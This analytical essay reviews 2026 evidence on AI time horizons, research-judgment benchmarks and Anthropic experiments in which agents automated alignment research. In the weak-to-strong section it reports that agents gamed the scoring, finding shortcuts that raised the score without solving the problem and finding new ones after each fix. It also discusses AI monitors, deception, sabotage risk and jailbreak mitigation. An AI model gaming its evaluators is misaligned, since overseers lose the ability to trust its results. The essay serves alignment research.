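METR published results from new tasks in November. Some would take a person far longer than the original tasks, and others are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on the largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with a best of about an hour in March 2025.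 On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can reliably do 27 hours of work. METR's standard method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer on a logarithmic scale. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the chance of success is:

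1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% for any value of b. If b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks.

The growth rate is more dependable than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were consistently too long or too short, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR's fastest people attempted the hardest tasks, because their times would make those tasks look too short.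 This possible bias remains untested.

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by then. The November result is much closer to the January forecast than to the later guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Progress on checkable software tasks was very fast in 2026, but perhaps not as fast as it looked in February.

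The open-ended tasks include work that AI research would require but that gives no clear, fast feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, and METR staff considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

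Models usually matched or beat people on coding and optimisation but fell short of them in assessing arguments. These results support the view that models perform at a higher level on checkable tasks than on judgment tasks. Scores on programming and philosophy would not normally be comparable, but comparing each with human performance puts them on a common scale. The comparison is imperfect because the people who wrote code may have been more or less expert in their field than those who assessed arguments were in theirs.

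The results for evaluation design are harder to interpret because they depend on what the staff counted as useful. The staff might have rejected both a worthless design and one that an expert could repair in an hour, so a total of zero doesn't show how close the models came. The reviewers' approvals in March likewise did not show how much Claude Opus 4 had improved.

There is less evidence that the rates of improvement differ. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which counts against the idea that progress only happens on work with an exact evaluator. But it is hard to tell whether that improvement is faster or slower than a doubling every 3.6 months. Time horizons work because people can finish a software task and record how long it took. An hour spent designing an evaluation may produce a good idea or nothing, so time is a much less meaningful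 measure of that work.

Both open-ended tasks also affect how fast other work becomes checkable. As long as people have to design evaluations, the supply of evaluators will grow only as fast as people can build them. AI judges could substitute for an exact score, and METR had already asked in August 2025 how well such judges could replace automatic checks in training. A model that assesses arguments worse than people do would be a poor judge of conceptual alignment research, which consists largely of arguments.

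### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt ran a less formal comparison for Redwood Research. In early 2026 he wrote software that coordinates several AI agents on one project, then used it with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on several kinds of tasks. The table shows his estimates of how much useful work the agents completed, measured in the time a skilled person would have needed.

| Work | How easy it was to check | Useful work completed |
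|---|---|---|
| Large software projects | Easy | 3 to 12 months |
| Improving a well-optimised result in AI research | Easy | A few days to just over a week |
| Parts of small, fairly simple safety research projects | Mixed | A day to a few weeks |

Greenblatt estimated that each of the two software projects would take 3 to 30 person-years. In one, the AI came close to or surpassed an existing commercial product in some respects, although its version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, its program was impressive but would probably remain worse than the best open-source one. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and later had to remind the agents to keep working and tidy their code. The AI led the work under supervision and needed very little human time for the amount of work done.

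In the safety projects, poor judgment was the main obstacle. The agents made bad choices or judged a result to be good when it was not. Greenblatt often compensated by having them work much more thoroughly, which included a lot of low-value work. This would be very expensive in projects that need large training runs.

The AI research task is the most informative row because the agents made only about a week's progress even though their work was easy to check automatically. They were poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and dividing their effort among them. They mostly made small adjustments, and they wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. Their progress was limited partly because people had already optimised the result, which left less room for improvement. Still, the agents got much further on a large software project that was also easy to check. Whether a task needs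 new ideas may therefore predict how soon it is automated about as well as whether an evaluator is available.

Greenblatt estimated from his own trials and similar work by others that time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's original tasks. He had previously expected a factor of about four, and considered a factor well over 100 plausible. As of March 2026, he put the horizon on the easily checked tasks at between a month and several years, assuming the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 20 gives 240 hours, or about six working weeks.

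This is an expert's estimate from a small number of projects, rather than a fit to a large set of scored tasks. It also does not compare checkable tasks with judgment tasks, because software could score METR's original tasks too. Greenblatt thinks most of the difference arose because the agents could easily check their work and improve it step by step, and because the METR tasks still unsolved were not typical software work. He thinks better coordinating software would explain a smaller part. The factor of 20 therefore combines the effects of a better evaluator, easier-to-divide tasks, and less need for ideas. The gap between these software tasks and real judgment tasks could be even larger.

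Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades, but would probably succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. If the 50% horizon is 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon is 20 hours, b in the formula above is about 0.5, so success would fall very slowly as tasks get longer.

Even a 50% success rate is useful with a good check, because four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time, and a test suite could identify it. A model with equal horizons on checkable tasks and judgment tasks would therefore still be easier to use for the checkable ones.

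### How long the gap would last

A gap between time horizons can be turned into a delay. If horizons on harder-to-check tasks are g times shorter and double every d months, the time they need to reach the present horizon on easily checked tasks is:

delay = d × log₂(g)

A 20-fold gap is about 4.3 doublings. At METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be 16 months. The table also shows what would happen if harder-to-check tasks improved half as fast.

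| Gap between horizons | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| 20 times | 16 months | 31 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 48 months |

If both kinds of task improve at the same rate, the delay stays constant. The forecast order would be correct, but harder-to-check work would follow a year or two later. If progress on that work were half as fast, each further doubling on the easily checked tasks would add 3.6 months to the delay.

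Typical work at AI companies could be further behind. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside the companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which would make them 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked software tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be 19 to 21 months. He did not think this gap between company work and METR's tasks was growing quickly, but Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using newer company data, that real work is falling further behind.

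These delays assume that each doubling is equally hard, but that isn't true over the whole range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. The 20-fold gap lies well above 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't inflate it. However, few of METR's original tasks take a person weeks, so the pattern at that length is mostly guesswork.

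Greenblatt expects later doublings to become easier on checkable software tasks. An agent that can find and fix all its own mistakes could keep working on a project of any length, so beyond some point each doubling should take less time than the one before. Agents would reach this point later on judgment tasks, where they catch fewer of their mistakes. The gap between the two rates of doubling would then grow for a while, even if the models' underlying judgment were improving steadily.

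He also believes that judgment is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out long tasks. Among these sources, this is the clearest support for a difference in the rate of improvement, but it is based on his experience working with the models. He suggests one possible reason: judgment improves mainly through pretraining, except in fields where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, and pretraining has progressed perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall.

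If that explanation is right, the gap in rate may already have narrowed. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's seems to have fallen somewhat faster too. Models from late 2026 should then show unusually large gains on judgment tasks, including in fields where their developers had no exact score to train on.

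## Progress in research judgment without an exact check

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is skill at choosing questions, experiments and interpretations before anyone knows the outcome. It has no exact evaluator, so steady progress in it would be the strongest evidence against the forecast. Researchers have built several tests of this skill since late 2025, and models have clearly improved on some but not all. None of the tests covers models released after August 2026, so they can't yet show whether the faster fall in pretraining loss has also sped up progress in judgment.

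### Choosing the next step in a research session

In June 2026, Anthropic published a test based on sessions from January to March in which its researchers worked with Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

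Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each figure is based on only 129 moments, so it has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The 13-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A score above 50% doesn't mean that a model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally skilled, each with a 70% chance of suggesting a good step, independently of each other. At the moments when the researcher's step was bad, the model's step will still be good 70% of the time, so the model will seem much better.

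Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This choice of moments favours the researcher for the same reason. If a share q of all moments are detours and the rest are strong steps, the model's overall success rate is roughly:

64% × q + 20% × (1 − q)

The model would beat the researcher half the time only if about 68% of all moments were detours. If one in five moments were detours, it would win about 29% of the time. These estimates are rough because many moments fall between the two groups and the 20% figure covers several models. Still, they suggest the researchers had better judgment overall.

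The choice of moments can't easily explain the improvement between models, since they all faced the same 129. The judging might explain some of it. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, which had gone badly, but had to estimate the outcome of the model's step, which nobody had tried. It may also rate the writing style of newer Claude models more highly. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't simply favour AI suggestions, but it doesn't rule out a preference for newer models over older ones.

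### Rating arguments that have no answer key

There is a longer record of progress on conceptual questions, which people can't settle by experiment or proof. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into one score.

| Benchmark | Weight | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments about topics such as philosophy and AI risk | Agreement with expert ratings |
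| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | Logical consistency |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers |

Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, where 0 is random guessing. The best possible score is about 91, because expert ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA:

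0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

This record contradicts any version of the forecast in which models improve only where an exact evaluator exists. However, 40% of the index comes from tests that software can score without expert ratings. DTBench has an answer key, and ACCoRD can be scored using only the rules of logic. For example, a model makes a mistake if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, whether or not A is true. A model could be perfectly consistent in this way and still have poor judgment.

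LMCA is a judgment task, and Epoch AI describes its score as the correlation between a model's ratings and experts' ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all 1,461 arguments, so a high score partly means the model shares one person's standards. But where several experts rated the same argument, they agreed with one another more closely than models agreed with them. The standards are therefore not just one person's, and models still have room to improve, as in METR's test with philosophical arguments.

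The three parts of the index differ as the forecast predicts. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best models remain well below the ceiling on the other two parts. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. That would put LMCA, which tests judgment, about a year behind DTBench, which has an answer key, though DTBench may just be easier.

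### Picking the better research proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice of which research project to pursue, a decision that comes before any experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 prompts that described a problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

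When the researchers worked alone, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, for which they treated the researcher's preference as the correct answer.

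Human accuracy was estimated from the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the answer. These scores agreed with the answer 77% of the time. A stricter method, limited to researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covered only 50 pairs.

The table shows how a selection of the 19 models did.

| Model | Released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
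| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |

Scores show no clear trend by release date. The five models released by February 2026 averaged 50%, and the 14 released from April onwards averaged 52%. If 19 models guessed at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the luckiest would typically get about 60%. The actual scores have the same spread and the same maximum.

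Fable 5 may still have been doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than chance. In those pairs, both proposals came from the same prompt, and the models often focused on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. This error therefore explains part of the gap with people, and developers could probably correct it.

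The human advantage of 77% against 60% depends heavily on discussion, and the models had no equivalent. Before the discussions, even researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap between their scores agreed with others only 59% of the time on proposals from different prompts. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. In about a quarter of cases, though, the researchers disagreed about factual predictions that only experiments can settle, such as how well a technique would generalise.

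### Predicting which papers will be cited

TastyBench, released in December 2025, is among the earlier attempts to measure research taste that Baig and colleagues list. It used later citations instead of expert opinion as its standard. Its developers ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A language model summarised each paper's core idea without its results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the developers turned these choices into a second ranking.

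Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at matching the citation ranking. Telling them that only citations mattered made no difference, and longer summaries helped little. The models came out within a few months of one another, so the result shows that skill was low in 2025 but not how fast it was improving.

Later models did much better on a similar but easier task. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, asked models which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. GPT-5.4 Thinking was right 81.6% of the time, without special training for the task. The two papers in each pair had very different citation counts, whereas every paper in TastyBench had at least 20 citations and dealt with the same narrow subject. The models also saw each paper's abstract, which often gives the results, and recognising a successful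 paper takes less foresight than choosing a promising experiment.

Citations are a proxy metric. Papers on fashionable topics or by well-known authors get more of them, and a paper can gather many because other researchers keep refuting it. TASTE avoids this problem, but its labels are opinions about projects that nobody has carried out.

### How developers can train judgment

Verifiable-reward training needs an automatic check of the answer. Developers who lack one can still get a training signal from several other sources.

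| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned grader | A second model scores or compares the attempts | The model may learn what the grader likes |
| Written rubric | A grader scores each attempt against a list of criteria | The list may leave out what matters |
| Expert preferences | Experts choose the better of two attempts | Expert time is costly, and experts disagree |
| Later outcomes | Citations or experimental results supply the reward | Results take time and may measure popularity |
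| Transfer | Skills carry over from pretraining or checkable tasks | They may not carry over |

Tong and colleagues tried two of these routes. To train models on later outcomes, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million on the preprint site arXiv. They then used verifiable-reward training to teach the models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7% for a 30-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3, and from 58.1% to 77.3% for a 4-billion-parameter version. The larger model also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its citation training data.

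Part of this gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. One very small model scored 5.3% before training, far below a coin toss, presumably because it often chose by position. Training could raise such a score just by making the model consistent. This concern applies less to the larger Qwen3 model, which scored much higher before training. Its accuracy also improved on pairs matched by author and institution.

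For the second route, Tong and colleagues used the trained 4-billion-parameter model as a grader to train another model, which read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The grader compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models then compared ideas the model proposed before and after this training, and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time.

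When the researchers repeated the training with a grader that had not learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%. The citation data therefore added 8.5 points, and most of the gain came from following the preferences of an ordinary language model. Language models also did the final judging, so the new ideas may have scored higher partly because they appeal more to language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas in experiments.

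Expert preferences are closer to what developers want than citations are, but they take far longer to collect. In TASTE, each researcher spent about 18 minutes alone on a prompt and 12 minutes discussing it. With four researchers on each of 45 prompts, that comes to 90 hours, or roughly one expert hour for each of the benchmark's 92 pairs. At that rate, a dataset as large as the one built from citations would take about 720,000 expert hours. Citations reflect the preferences of a whole field, whereas *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026) deal with the taste of individual researchers.

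Models can also learn the wrong lesson from a small set of preferences. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' past choices in the models' prompts, Opus 5's accuracy fell from 46% to 35%, while Kimi K3's rose from 58% to 65%. The models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Giving the models the researchers' written rubric instead raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2 points. These experiments changed the prompt, but a grader could apply the same rubric during training and use the total score as the reward.

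Transfer is the biggest challenge to the forecast because it requires no evaluator for judgment. The evidence for transfer is mixed. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers also rose, from 64.4% to 70.9%. But Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, was close to chance on TASTE, as was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at checkable tasks, or even at another judgment task, does not reliably carry over to choosing research projects.

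### Two ways to read the evidence

On one reading, the forecast is failing because judgment improves without an exact evaluator. The timing partly supports this. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index began rising almost two years before its developers published it, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 before the sessions in its next-step test took place. AI companies could not have trained those earlier models on these tests. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be like explaining why a joke is funny, a skill that models lacked for a while and then acquired.

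Models have improved on these tests but are still far from automating research judgment. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model than any in these tests, did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones, according to its system card. In biology tests, it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to build on a user's framing of a problem when it should have questioned that framing. Models could therefore improve at judgment for years without contradicting the predicted order of automation.

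On the other reading, the forecast still holds because developers built approximate evaluators before research judgment improved. They have trained models on human preferences for years, and they can now add rubrics, AI graders and records of past outcomes. Progress in judgment would follow from better evaluators, as the forecast predicts. The results from citation training fit this reading well, since accuracy rose after the researchers created a large set of scored examples.

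If approximate evaluators count, no result can contradict the forecast. Nobody can show that models have improved at a task without some way to score them, so every recorded improvement supports the forecast. If models fail to improve, a defender can say that the evaluator was not good enough.

The prediction that tasks with better evaluators automate first becomes testable again if researchers measure each evaluator's quality before they look at progress on the task. Cost and speed are easy to record. To measure exactness, researchers could check how often the evaluator's scores agree with independent experts or later results. To measure resistance to gaming, they could check how much of that agreement remains after a model has trained against the evaluator.

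TASTE already reports figures for some of these, such as about one expert hour per pair and 77% agreement. Resistance to gaming is the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to train a model on the evaluator's scores and then ask new experts whether its work had improved. They could then rank tasks by evaluator quality, publish the ranking and compare models' progress on the tasks over the next year. The forecast would have failed if models improved just as fast on the lowest-ranked tasks.

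Such a comparison would also have to allow for noisy labels, which can hide real progress. Suppose that in TASTE the researcher who supplied an answer and the one who checked it were each right with probability r, independently of each other. They would agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 77% implies that r is about 0.87. A model that is right with probability a would then match the labels with probability:

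0.87a + 0.13(1 − a)

Even a perfect model would score only 87% on TASTE. If a model's true accuracy rose by 13 points, its score would rise by less than 10, which is within the benchmark's margin of error. The flat results are therefore compatible with an improvement as large as the one in Anthropic's next-step test. The comparison would need enough fresh expert labels for each task to detect a change of a few points.

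Knowing when developers began training models on a new grader or set of preferences would also help, because it would show whether the models had already begun to improve. AI companies rarely publish when they began using a particular grader, so outsiders can't tell whether the models that improved on the Conceptual Reasoning Index had already trained on something similar.

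## Experiments in automating alignment research

In the forecast, alignment research is automated last because today's tests are only proxies for how future models will behave. But in two Anthropic experiments in 2026, AI agents did alignment research with little human help and outscored human researchers. Both experiments used problems that could be scored automatically, so they help show whether the timing of automation depends on having an evaluator or on the subject of the research.

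### Why good feedback is scarce

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money could train it on the value of a virtual trading account, then a real account, then a whole company. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more money, but the developer could probably survive a few failures and learn from them. Research on aligning superintelligent AI may have no such middle steps. A direct test could end in catastrophe, and safe substitutes, such as asking experts whether the research looks good, could mislead.

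Capabilities research also requires judgment about which ideas to pursue, but disappointing benchmark results eventually reveal the bad ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences correct their mistakes in a similar way, through later experiments. In alignment research, that correction may come too late.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make such mistakes harder to find, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of the same model also tend to miss the same errors, so having one check another's work may add little.

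*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that researchers in other fields also struggle to verify the value of their work and depend on conceptual breakthroughs, though perhaps to a lesser degree. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, which includes much experimental alignment research, but he expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate. He also thinks automated experimental research could help automate the rest of alignment research.

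### A forecast that safety research will speed up later

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. A tenfold speed-up might not require full automation. The author rated ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI could speed up more easily, and took a weighted average. The quality of feedback and how little the work depends on scarce computing power had the most weight. The other factors were the need for new insight, task length, training data, commercial incentives, and the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work.

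| Area | Feedback quality | Low dependence on compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Control of possibly hostile AI | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internals) | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising more capable AI) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| **Capabilities** | | | |
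| Software that turns models into agents | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Training and running efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation and selection | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Training after pretraining | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Pretraining algorithms | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Without the feedback ratings, the averages would be 6.02 and 5.94, so nearly all of the gap depends on those ratings. The compute ratings narrow the gap, because extra AI labour can't replace expensive training runs. Pretraining research therefore scores below three of the five safety areas.

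The author spent about a week on the forecast and combined personal ratings with ratings from AI chatbots. The author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The results depend on uncertain weights, and AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter much less.

One commenter argued that feedback on capabilities will get worse too. Directly testing whether a model can do week-long tasks takes a week, so developers will need quicker proxies. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency work, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged, and for pretraining, where loss is already a good proxy.

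### Training a strong model from a weak teacher

Scalable oversight has the second-lowest overall rating in the table, but Anthropic's first experiment automated research on a problem from that area. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two models. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers want the stronger model to learn the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

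They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's test score, S is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the score the strong model would reach after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that brings it to 80% has a PGR of 1.

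*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as changing how much each training example counts. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned their PGR.

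One of their methods, which scored 0.78, worked as follows:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and showing the answers in both orders.
2. Estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong, based on its confidence and on whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the two models' opinions into corrected labels.
4. Train the strong model on these labels, use its predictions to correct them further, and train again.

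The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. The researchers only tuned existing methods, and the agents had about seven times as many hours as two people working eight-hour days. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some found shortcuts that raised the PGR without solving the problem. The researchers disqualified those entries, but they had not predicted any of the shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

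Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new data, which gave a fairer test, the best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half that. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

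Wen and colleagues also tried the four-step method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The method requires the strong model to have a fairly clear preference between answers, and on the production data its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out those preferences well, because they tried only the simplest way of asking. The trial provides no evidence that the agents' methods can help production models, though a single failure is only weak evidence that they can't.

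### Ten measurable alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

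In each round, an agent proposed a way to train a small model and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and separate software scored the result.

For each benchmark, the software calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

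gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Like PGR, the score on each benchmark was the share of a gap that a method closed, here with a perfect score as the ceiling. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The software also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

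The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flawed goals. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The researchers then audited the trained models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the conversation. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. The method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the methods for the other failures worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The largest model in these tests had only 14 billion parameters.

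For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each method. For three of these failures, none of the researchers' methods both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The table shows the other four.

| Failure | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea | Hours until agents did better |
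|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 51% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 7.4 |

The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. One human idea for deception closed 68% of the gap but failed the check on general abilities, which its author might have been able to fix. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas.

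For a similar amount of money, a company could buy one untested idea from a human or about 150 tested ideas from agents. At $150 an hour, one human idea cost up to $1,200. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus perhaps a few hundred dollars for chips.

A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reports that the winning methods had the side effect of lowering instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check usually caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The revision therefore describes the methods as "largely preserving" general abilities, while the original omitted "largely".

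The last part of the study was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 datasets and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. Anthropic reports 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, while the full training must address many others.

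### Tasks and whole fields

Anthropic chose these problems deliberately. It describes weak-to-strong supervision as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single, objective score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure. The experiments support the idea that how early a task automates depends more on its evaluator than on its subject, since agents could do alignment research once it had an automatic score that took few resources to compute. They also count against ranking whole fields by how soon they will automate and placing alignment last. By August 2026, agents had led these alignment projects, while there was no comparable public example of AI leading architecture research at full scale.

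The experiments don't contradict the more careful version of the forecast, because its last step includes only the judgment tasks in alignment research, and neither experiment tested those. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the evaluator from the effect of investment, because Anthropic both wanted these problems solved and paid for the scoring.

The August study gives better evidence about evaluators in the experiments that changed the scoring but kept the subject the same. In one run, agents tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, each of three eight-agent teams used a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but its winning method had almost no average effect on the others.

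In the main experiment, agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and their gains carried over to a new one. A single automatic score was enough for agents to do the research and make measurable progress, but they needed a more demanding evaluator to produce a method that worked elsewhere.

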